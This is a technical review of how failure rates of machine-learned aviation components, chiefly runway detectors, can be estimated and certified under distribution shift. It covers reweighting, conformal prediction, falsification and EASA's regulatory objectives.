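Experts may not know all the limits, especially where parameters interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working backward from recorded operation. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded condition as a point and surround it with a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls toward 0 with distance. They combine these into one score:

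α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over all recorded points

Two points that each contribute 0.5 give a condition a score of 0.75. The condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

The method sets the width of each function from the distance to the nearest point. Points in well-populated regions get wide functions that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. Engineers choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the method uses held-out records to find the matching threshold. If they know of conditions that must be excluded, the method narrows the most influential functions until the score for those conditions is low enough.

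Christensen and colleagues tested this on data for two early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked a million new points for each against the known domain. Over 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain were inside it, compared with 79% of all points for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one.

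With the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, the method recognized only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. It left out large parts of the known domain because they contained no recorded states. This error is conservative, but it could make a system unavailable in conditions it handles well.

The method also works when the domain has holes. In a test with an excluded region, the simplest alternative, which draws the smallest convex shape around all the points, wrongly accepted 55% of the excluded points. The new method accepted 4% of them, and 0.55% after the researchers marked the region as excluded.

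The resulting domain describes the limits of the operating conditions, not how often each condition occurs. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records of the same condition, so one that occurs every day affects the domain no more than one that occurred once. They keep the counts as separate evidence. They warn that unsafe conditions remain inside the domain if they appear in the records. They have not tested what happens when conditions change between development and operation. The threshold relies on future conditions being exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is slightly weaker than iid, but it also fails when conditions change.

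### Measured drops in runway detection

Chigot and colleagues measured how nightfall affects runway detection. They trained a standard object detector on 1,000 real daytime images and tested it on 200 day and 200 night images from eight other airports. They scored it by average precision, which rewards finding runways and penalizes false detections, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the predicted box must match the true one.

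| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The first detector's score fell by 43 points at night, a loss of about three-quarters. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large drop, even though images from eight airports provide far fewer than 200 independent samples. Synthetic night images recovered much of the loss, but the mixed set still left a gap of 23 points between day and night.

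Dario and colleagues altered test images to imitate weather and camera faults. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The error rate was 20% on unaltered images.

| Change to the images | Mild | Medium | Severe |
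|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 39% | 41% |
| Brightness | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| Defocus | 25% | 42% | 62% |
| Random sensor noise | 32% | 60% | 82% |

Fog reduced performance the least, and faults that a worn or badly adjusted camera might produce reduced it the most. These results suggest that a test program that varies only the weather would miss some of the largest drops. The fog was only an image effect, and real fog can do more harm because it can hide a distant runway completely.

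*YOLO-RWY* (2024) gives the clearest numbers on how performance drops from synthetic to real images. Its runway detector for drones, trained only on synthetic LARD images, had an average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.760 on synthetic test images, 0.611 on real images of ordinary landings and 0.413 on real images of difficult ones. Further training on real images raised the score on difficult landings to 0.579. The detector's design changes improved the synthetic score by 0.8% and the score on difficult real landings by 18.7%, so developers who tested only on synthetic images would have seen almost no benefit from them.

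The drop may have occurred partly because the runways in the real images are small or indistinct, not only because the model learned from a simulator. When the developers doubled the height and width of the input images, the score over all real images rose from 0.578 to 0.707.

Unfamiliar airports may lower a detector's score even more than the change from synthetic to real images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) reports that two detectors trained on synthetic LARD images scored 0.971 and 0.941, by the same measure, on held-out images from the same collection. The held-out set is exactly a fifth of the images, which suggests that they were split at random and that many runways appear in both the training and held-out sets. *YOLO-RWY* scored 0.760 on synthetic images of airports absent from its training data. The comparison is rough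 because the models differ, but the gap of about 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that *YOLO-RWY* lost between synthetic and ordinary real images.

The same two detectors reached 97% and 98% average precision on a test set that mixed real and synthetic images, but these combined scores don't rule out a drop in performance from synthetic to real images. The scoring also accepted boxes that cut off part of the runway, although the next stage of the landing system needs all four corners. When a box had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Enlarging the boxes by a margin calculated from held-out images raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

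A detector's performance can also drop when the simulator changes. Bougacha and colleagues used the same aircraft positions in all five of their image sources, so the scenes were nearly identical and differed mainly in appearance. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four. Training on all five gave the best average result. A detector that fails when the simulator changes has probably learned features of the simulator, but even a detector that passes has not been tested on images from a real camera.

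The gap can be small when the simulation copies the place where the model will operate. *FalconGym* (2025) describes a small drone that flies through gates, guided by a vision model trained entirely in a photorealistic simulation of its tracks. After filtering, its average position error was 26 centimeters in the simulation and 27.3 centimeters in reality. A developer could try this for a detector used at 20 known airports, but not for one that has to work at any paved runway.

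Generated data can also work well outside vision. *How we trained aviation AI on data that never existed*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that models trained on artificial flight records did nearly as well as those trained on real ones at tasks such as predicting delays, and sometimes matched them. SINTEF produced the artificial records with generative models that learn the statistical structure of real ones. Artificial records help where privacy rules prevent sharing, but they provide little evidence about conditions that the original records lack.

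The model in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) located runway corners to within half a pixel on average, but on images split at random from the LARD training data. The paper calls for further studies on real-world images and warns that the model may be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (October 2026) still described the gap between simulation and reality as a major challenge for drone vision.

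## Can failure rates be recalculated for the conditions of operation?

If developers know how often a runway detector fails in each condition, their test data don't have to match the operational distribution. They can measure the miss rate in clear daylight, in night rain and so on, then average these rates according to each condition's share of real operation:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of condition k in service) × (failure rate in condition k)

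Suppose a detector misses the runway in 0.5% of images in clear daylight and 10% in night rain. An airline with 90% of its images from clear daylight and 10% from night rain can expect the detector to miss the runway in 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% of images, or 1.45%. Another airline with a 60–40 split can calculate its own rate, 4.3%, without repeating the tests.

This calculation replaces "identically distributed" with two narrower assumptions. Developers must know how often each condition occurs in service, and the detector must fail at the same rate in each condition as it did in the tests. The tests within each condition must still be independent.

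Errors in the estimated shares have a limited effect on the miss rate here. Each percentage point of operation that moves from clear daylight to night rain adds about 0.1 points to the miss rate, so an airline that estimates its share of night rain at 10% to 15% gets a rate between 1.45% and 1.9%. Even if the shares are unknown, no mix of the two conditions gives a rate above 10%.

It is harder to check that a model will fail as often in a given condition in service as it did in tests. "Night rain" includes drizzle at a brightly lit airport and a downpour at a dark one, and if the tests contained mostly drizzle, 10% underestimates the failure rate for an airline that often meets downpours. Developers can split the category, but Lacasa and colleagues point out that the data needed to sample every combination of conditions grow exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with three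 levels each give 59,049 combinations. At 300 failure-free tests per combination, enough to show a failure rate below 1%, developers would need almost 18 million tests.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes that applicants state the expected proportions of operating conditions as part of the operational design domain (ODD). It also proposes including rare corner cases in the test set and weighting them by how likely they are in operation, which requires knowing those proportions.

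### Importance weighting

The same idea works without categories. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the tests, Q(x) its probability in operation, and e(x) 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With the weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

Σ e(x) · Q(x) = Σ e(x) · w(x) · P(x)

The left side is the failure rate in operation. The right side is an average over the test distribution, so developers can estimate it by multiplying each test result by its weight and averaging the products. If night rain makes up 10% of the test images and 40% of operation, and clear daylight makes up the rest of both, each night-rain image gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and each clear-daylight image gets a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67.

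Large weights make the estimate less precise, because a few images then decide the result. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The table applies it to 10,000 independent test images, 1,000 of which show night rain.

| Night rain in operation | Overall miss rate | Weight of a night-rain image | Effective sample size |
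|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 2 | 9,000 |
| 40% | 4.3% | 4 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 7.15% | 7 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |

The rule is too optimistic when the failures are concentrated in the heavily weighted images, as they are here. In the 40% row, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 images of night rain, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 2,800 images drawn from operation.

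Developers who can choose their test images can estimate the operational failure rate better with a deliberately unrepresentative test set than with a representative one, provided that the shares they expect for each operating condition are right. If they expect 40% night rain, they get the most precise estimate from 10,000 images by taking about 7,400 of them in night rain, where results vary most. That estimate is about as precise as one from 15,600 images drawn at random from operation.

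Weighting requires much more data when the conditions of interest are rare in the sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the available data but 1% of use, which gives it a weight of about 21. Older worst-case bounds treat the whole sample as 21 times smaller. The paper shows that this is too pessimistic for a tolerated error rate of 5%, because the relevant factor is the average weight over the most heavily weighted 5% of use, which is 5.2. This result helps little in aviation, because for any tolerated error rate below 1% the average is taken entirely within the rare group and the factor is 21 again.

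A direct count gives a similar result. Of 10,000 test images, five would come from the rare group. If the model passes on all five, it may still fail on up to 45% of that group, at 95% confidence, which would add up to 0.45 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Developers sometimes clip large weights to make the estimate less variable. Clipping the weight of 21 to 5 leaves 0.8% of operation out of the estimate, so the true failure rate could be up to 0.8 percentage points higher than estimated. An error of that size may be acceptable if the failure rate limit is 5%, but it is too large for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

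If a condition never occurs in the tests, P(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. When snow makes up 2% of operation and the tests contain none, developers know only that the overall failure rate lies between 0.98 times the measured rate, if the model never fails in snow, and 2 percentage points more than that, if it always does.

The weights must also be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues note that developers can do this from a large set of unlabelled inputs, which an airline could record on ordinary flights before the model enters service. A common method is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from operational ones and convert its odds into weights. This works for a few measured quantities, such as visibility and sun angle. It may fail badly with raw images, because a classifier can probably tell a simulated runway from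 a real one almost every time, which makes the weights either enormous or close to zero.

### Bayesian safety validation

Developers can choose which conditions to test in a simulator. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing conditions that help estimate a system's probability of failure. The researchers, from Stanford University and Xwing, tested the method on a neural network that finds runways in images from the flight simulator X-Plane.

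Each test had an approach path angle from 1 to 7 degrees and a distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The researchers also defined an operational distribution, in which angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 and short distances are more likely than long ones. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

The method fits a surrogate, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts whether the detector will fail at any given angle and distance. The surrogate here is a Gaussian process, so each prediction comes with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the points already tested. Every round adds three tests:

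1. a point where the surrogate is very uncertain, with a preference for common conditions that fades as the rounds go on;
2. a point near the edge of a predicted failure region, where the predicted chance of failure is about one half;
3. a random point from inside the predicted failure regions, with common conditions more likely.

The simulator renders the three images, the detector processes them, and the method refits the surrogate. At the end, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two ranges and calculates

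Σ p(x) · g(x) / Σ p(x)

where p(x) is the operational probability of a grid point and g(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure there.

After 333 rounds, the detector had failed on 571 of 999 images. That 57% depends on how strongly the method favoured images likely to cause failures. Weighting the results by the operational distribution gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 images. At that rate, 999 random draws from the operational distribution would have produced about six failures, for which the binomial interval runs from 0.2% to 1.3%.

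Moss and colleagues also tested the method on artificial problems with known answers. For a problem with a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, 999 tests gave an estimate within 0.7% of the true probability. Fitting the same surrogate to points on a grid, or scattered in other standard ways, gave errors of 26% to 58%. Another problem had two separate failure regions and allowed only 90 tests. The average error was 3.6% with all three kinds of test, but 25% without the exploratory kind, since a search that only refines known failures can overlook a whole region.

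These results depend on failures forming regions large enough to find. Bishop's work on reactor programs gives some reason to expect that they do, but the isolated glitches that Cima and colleagues describe could lie between the tested points and never show up in the surrogate. Moss and colleagues provide a confidence interval for systems that behave randomly, but not for the grid calculation they use for a fixed model.

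Moss and colleagues emphasize that the answer also depends heavily on the operational distribution. Suppose a detector failed only on approaches steeper than 4 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, 2.3% of approaches are that steep, but with 0.3 degrees only 0.04% are. Their distribution of distances gives less than 5% of the weight to images taken from beyond 2 miles. But an aircraft that flies toward the runway at a steady speed spends as much time between 3 and 4 miles out as between 1 and 2, so about half the camera's images come from beyond 2 miles. The weighting seems to express how much a detection matters at each distance. That is reasonable, but if so, the result isn't the share of images on which the detector fails.

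Durand and colleagues used the method in a complete certification argument for the same kind of detector, with a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches. They stopped after 33 rounds for the sake of the example and reported a failure probability of 0.58%, or 58 times the limit. The earlier paper gives exactly the same figure, although Durand and colleagues describe a narrower spread of angles, a wider spread of distances and a tenth as many rounds, so their result is best read as an illustration. It is also the probability of a miss at one randomly drawn position, so comparing it with a limit per approach would take a further step.

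The proposed remedies are more useful than the number. The applicant could switch the detector on only within 2 miles of the runway, which changes the operational distribution without changing the model. Developers could retrain the model, as long as the certification team described the failures only in general terms and withheld the images on which the model failed. Flight crews could also fly some of the tested points to check the simulator.

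That last check matters most because the recalculation assumes that the simulator is faithful, instead of assuming that the test data were sampled at random from operation. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator and the real camera lead to different results in fewer than 1 in 100 conditions, developers need 300 matched flight points without a disagreement. For 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000, about as many as they would need to test the detector directly. The certification set of Durand and colleagues contains 3,488 real images from nine flights.

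### Falsification

Moss and colleagues distinguish estimating a failure probability from falsification, which is finding any input that makes the system fail. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, applied falsification to a simulated light aircraft landing at Ann Arbor, Michigan. They specified five limits for the last 800 meters of the approach, covering forward, sideways and vertical speed and deviation from the ideal path. They then used a tool called Breach to search for disturbances that would break one of these limits.

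Starting with perfect position data, the researchers increased the noise on one measurement at a time until Breach found a violation. It found none with errors of up to 6.5 meters in sideways position or 2.5 degrees in heading, but it tried only five noise samples at each level. The camera system's average errors were far smaller, about 0.3 meters and 0.04 degrees, and landings that used it from the normal starting point stayed within the limits.

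The researchers then started the aircraft off the ideal path, at a grid of 441 combinations of sideways and vertical displacement of up to 10 meters. With perfect data, the aircraft stayed within the limits from 6 meters on one side to 7 on the other. With the camera, the range shrank to between 4 and 6 meters. Some of the worst failures occurred when the aircraft swung so violently that the runway left the picture, which a test on recorded images would not reveal.

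The experiment doesn't give a failure rate, because its grid treats a 10-meter displacement as no less likely than a 1-meter one. Someone who knew how often aircraft arrive at each displacement could weight the results accordingly, at least for this airport and aircraft in still air. Not every violation is dangerous, since two real flights that the researchers checked, one by an airliner and one by a light aircraft, also broke the limit on forward speed. Falsification needs no assumption about frequencies because a counterexample shows only that the system can fail, not how often. A search that finds no counterexample shows little unless it was exhaustive.

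### Bounds over all nearby distributions

Developers who can't state the operational distribution may still be willing to limit how far it lies from the test distribution. They can then calculate the highest failure rate under any distribution within that limit. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this with the Hellinger distance H, given by

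H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) · Q(x))

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the model's failure rate is ε under the test distribution and H is at most ρ, the failure rate in operation is at most

ε + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

as long as ρ² is no more than 1 − √ε. The formula needs nothing about the inside of the model, so it works for large networks.

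When only the shares of conditions change, the sum in H² runs over the conditions. Going from 10% night rain to 40% gives an H² of about 0.065. With the original miss rate of 1.45%, the bound is 21.6%, while the true rate after the change is 4.3%, and no mix of the two conditions could give a miss rate above 10%. The bound is so much higher because it doesn't assume that behavior within each condition stays the same. It allows for the worst possible shift toward images that the detector gets wrong. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is more conservative than necessary when only one kind of shift occurs.

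Unlike weighting, the bound covers conditions missing from the tests. If a model never fails under the test distribution and 2% of operation takes place in a new condition, the formula bounds the failure rate at 2%, which is the rate if the model always fails in that condition.

Strict limits leave almost no room for the distribution to shift. If a model never fails under the test distribution and the limit is 1 failure in 10,000, the share of night rain could rise only from 10% to about 10.6% before the bound exceeded the limit. Developers would also have to justify the value of ρ, and Weber and colleagues call estimating it from data a largely open problem. Their version of the bound for a finite test set still requires independent samples from the test distribution.

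Other bounds use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits gradual changes such as slightly dimmer images. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the error in operation by the error under the test distribution plus the permitted distance times the model's sensitivity, which is how fast its error can change as the input changes. Formal verification can supply a guaranteed value for that sensitivity. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which presents a method for trials that use outside data, derives a worst-case rate equal to the original rate plus the permitted distance, up to a maximum of 1. Under that rule, a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a distance of at most 0.0001, even for a model that never fails in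 tests.

A test set is itself some distance from the distribution that produced it, and *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that this distance shrinks slowly as samples are added when inputs have many dimensions. For n dimensions and N samples, it is proportional to N to the power of −1/n. Halving the distance would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many samples for Lacasa and colleagues' model, which has 26 inputs, and far more for a model that takes images, which have thousands of dimensions.

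### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a runway detector, the set can be defined by a margin around the predicted box.

To find the margin, developers run the finished model on n labeled calibration images and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a tolerated error rate α, the margin is the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the margin is large enough with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any model and any distribution, as long as conditions don't change.

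*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* used an α of 30%, divided equally among the four sides of the box. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, slightly above the guaranteed 70%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. An α of 1 in 10,000, divided the same way, would require at least 39,999 calibration images. With fewer, the required position would be past the end of the sorted list of calibration errors, and the margin would be infinite.

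Weighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, using prediction intervals meant to contain the right value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test conditions. Weighting the calibration errors by the known ratio Q(x) / P(x) raised the figure to 90.8%, though it varied more from split to split because the effective sample size was smaller. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the method with two groups whose frequencies change, as those of clear daylight and night rain might. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that the guarantee is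 exact if the weights are right and approximate if they are approximately right.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. Pournaderi points out that with a large calibration set and no shift, the error rate of the installed margin exceeds α about half the time. An authority would want a guarantee for the installed margin itself, which requires making it wider and collecting more data. With weights of up to 4, an α of 5% and 95% confidence, Pournaderi's bound based on Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 9,600 calibration samples to give a usable result, while a sharper bound needs 1,100.

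If conditions drift in unknown ways, the system can adjust the margin as it goes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) replaces the fixed α with a value αₜ that changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each miss widens the next margin, and each success narrows it slightly. Since αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, adding up the steps shows that the share of misses over T predictions differs from α by at most (1 + γ) / (γT). This bound requires no assumption about how the data arise. With a γ of 0.01, it is about 0.1 percentage points after 100,000 images.

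But the guarantee holds only over the long run, and a landing is short. Suppose αₜ has drifted up to 0.3 during weeks of clear weather and the aircraft then enters fog. It could take about 30 misses, or three seconds at ten images per second, to bring αₜ back to zero. Below zero the margin is unlimited, so the system meets its target by allowing every possible answer, which is useless to an autopilot. Later versions react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is unknown. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises earlier predictions while keeping the long-run guarantee. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines how much extra error the long-run requirement can cause.

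With an adjustable margin, part of the system also keeps learning in service. Durand and colleagues exclude models that do so, because the aircraft would be flying with a version that nobody had verified. The system also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction to calculate errₜ. At a large airport, the instrument landing system could provide the aircraft's true position. Shoouri and colleagues study camera-based landing for small airports without this equipment, and they consider satellite positioning alone too imprecise for a fully automatic landing, especially in altitude.

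## What do regulators ask for where the assumption cannot be shown?

Reweighted test results, distance bounds and conformal margins each replace the iid assumption with another, and developers still have to convince an aviation authority that the new one holds. EASA has been working out since 2019 what evidence it would accept, and the FAA since about 2021. Neither has finished its rules for learned functions, so applicants rely on research reports, draft guidance and agreements on individual projects.

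### The W-shaped process

EASA's first project with Daedalean, on a neural network for landing guidance, ended in March 2020 with a report. EASA presented the report as a first major step toward "learning assurance", but noted that the work rested on certain assumptions and a specific use case. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that the report considered only non-recurrent networks, which process each image with no memory of earlier ones. A second project, on a camera system that detects other aircraft, produced the report by Cima and colleagues.

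Aviation engineers traditionally picture development as a V. On the way down they divide the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts, and on the way up they test the parts and then the whole. The 2020 report added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Once engineers have set requirements for the machine-learnt component, they go through seven steps:

1. Data management: they collect, label and process the training, validation and test data.
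2. Learning process management: they choose error measures, candidate designs and a rule for selecting a model.
3. Model training: they train versions and compare them on the validation set.
4. Learning process verification: they run the one chosen model on the test set to find out how well it generalizes and where it fails.
5. Model implementation: they convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
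6. Inference model verification and integration: they check that the converted model keeps its performance and stays within limits on running time and memory.
7. Independent data and learning verification: they check that everyone used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

Learning process verification uses errors on the test set to predict errors on new inputs, so it needs the data to be both independent and identically distributed. Cima and colleagues call the second condition "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance, meaning that inputs must fit the distribution developers identified from the requirements. They propose to check this with runtime monitors. But a monitor that examines one image at a time can only detect images unlike those used in development. If fog becomes ten times as common, each foggy image still resembles those images, so the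 failure rate can rise without the monitor rejecting anything.

The final check of the data has a similar weakness. If the requirements give the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) but not how often each condition occurs, a data set can meet them all and still contain those conditions in the wrong proportions.

Cima and colleagues also correct a misleading passage in the 2020 report about when developers may use the test set. Developers may not use the test set to choose a model, and they may evaluate several models on it only under careful control.

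Converting a model to run on the aircraft's hardware adds a risk largely unrelated to the test data. Developers may store the weights with fewer digits, so the onboard model differs slightly from the one they tested. They can run both versions on the same images and count disagreements. This takes many images but no labels, because the trained model supplies the reference answers. The images still have to be representative of those encountered in operation, since rounding may change the output only in dim or hazy scenes.

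### The objectives in EASA's Concept Paper

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them in a team (Level 2). EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can refer to the objectives in a Certification Review Item, which deals with a particular issue in one certification project.

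Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarize the main objectives from the point of view of three manufacturers. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds the objectives on covering the ODD. The last column of the table below shows where each objective depends on the iid assumption.

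| Objective | What EASA expects of applicants | Role of the iid assumption |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define how complete, accurate and well labeled the data must be, and verify the data | Representative data would satisfy the "identically distributed" half |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test on separate data that reflect operating conditions | The results predict performance in service only if both halves hold |
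| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalization | The usual bounds require both halves |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the model | A comparison on sampled inputs requires both halves |
| DM-08, LM-16 | Show that verification is complete across the ODD | Covering every condition requires neither half, but a failure rate for each condition does |

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the test data must be "independent", by which they mean separate from the training data. Ten thousand frames from ten flights would qualify if none of those flights supplied training images. If frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1, the ten thousand give about as precise an estimate as 99 statistically independent frames. An applicant could therefore meet the objective as worded and still greatly overstate the precision of the result.

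Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the generalization bounds in LM-04 to come from a mix of theory and extensive testing on "diverse and challenging datasets". Bounds from theory alone are usually too loose for large networks, so a useful bound will probably have to come from a test set. Deliberately difficult data help to find weaknesses, but a model's error rate on them is not its error rate in service.

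To show that the ODD has no gaps, EASA suggests dividing it into hypercubes, which are boxes in a space with one dimension per operating parameter. Developers can then check how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* calls this a significant hurdle when there are many parameters. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million boxes. One image per box leaves none empty, but at 95% confidence, a single passed test rules out only failure rates above 95% in that box. Showing a rate below 1% in one box takes 300 passed tests. Showing it for all million boxes at once, with the same confidence, takes about 1,700 per box, or 1.7 billion tests.

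Those tests also have to be a random sample of the conditions within the box, because two approaches with the same visibility, distance and sun angle can lead to very different airports. Testing within the box therefore still relies on the iid assumption, but over a smaller range of conditions.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues explain that EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the full system and "operational design domain" for those of the learned part. The second domain may be wider, because extra variety near the limits can improve training. But test images from conditions in which the system never operates should not count toward its failure rate in service.

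The objectives apply to a limited range of functions. EASA will at first accept only models that learn from labeled examples and finish training before use. It will also exclude learned components that contain items at development assurance level (DAL) A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance methods.

The amount of testing required is another good reason. Levels C and D normally correspond to major and minor failure conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the allowed failure rate takes about 300,000 independent flight hours without a failure for a major condition, 3,000 for a minor one and 30 million for a hazardous one. Even the 300,000 hours for level C are demanding, but a large fleet could eventually collect them.

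EASA also wants applicants to record data in service so that they can monitor safe use, reassess safety and investigate accidents. If the recordings include the model's inputs, they give developers the first direct sample of the operational distribution to compare with the mix of conditions in the test set. The recordings would not automatically include the correct output for each input, and developers would still have to count flights, rather than frames, as independent samples.

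### What the MLEAP project tested

The Concept Paper suggests means of compliance only where practicable, and EASA planned to complete them with the results of research projects. One of these projects was the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which EASA commissioned to look for practical methods. According to EASA, it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out.

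The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three uses of machine learning. One model transcribes air traffic controllers' speech and is meant to get no more than 10% of words wrong, despite noise and accents. Another detects dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

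The researchers drew on more than 80 references to assess whether data are complete and representative, and identified over 15 factors that affect this assessment, such as how the ODD is specified. They tested methods first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on the aviation data. The methods gave usable information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech. They dismissed few methods outright.

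However, no method measured completeness or representativeness directly. None isolated even a few of the factors, and every result needed careful interpretation by experts. The consortium recommends combining methods, with developers deriving data requirements from the ODD before collecting data and later using the trained model's behavior to find gaps and biases. This is sound advice for building a model, but a dataset is no longer a random sample of operation once developers add images because the model failed on similar ones. They therefore still need a separate test set to estimate the failure rate.

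Christensen, Stefani and colleagues point to a more basic problem in the MLEAP findings. To estimate how complete and representative a data set is, developers must already know the extent and distribution of the phenomena it should contain. For a runway detector, they would need to know how often haze, worn paint and low sun occur, alone and together. Developers who knew this could build a representative test set or reweight an existing one.

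MLEAP also updated the 2020 report's survey of generalization bounds. It warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalization, so a developer who used such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalizes worse.

The targets in these use cases are also much less strict than the limits for aircraft functions. Fifty-nine independent tests without an error are enough to show at least 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. A method that helps meet such a target may miss a condition that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 inputs.

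### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of these requirements, Article 10, requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It sets no threshold for "sufficiently" and does not mention independence between samples.

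The proposal covers data-driven systems and, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal provides a generic framework, which a second proposal planned for 2026 is to apply to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

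The second proposal will matter more for aircraft because it has to fit the generic requirements to existing certification rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving toward such domain-specific requirements. That month, EASA gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a list of recent work that included the first proposal but not the second. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows this phase of the work continuing until 2027.

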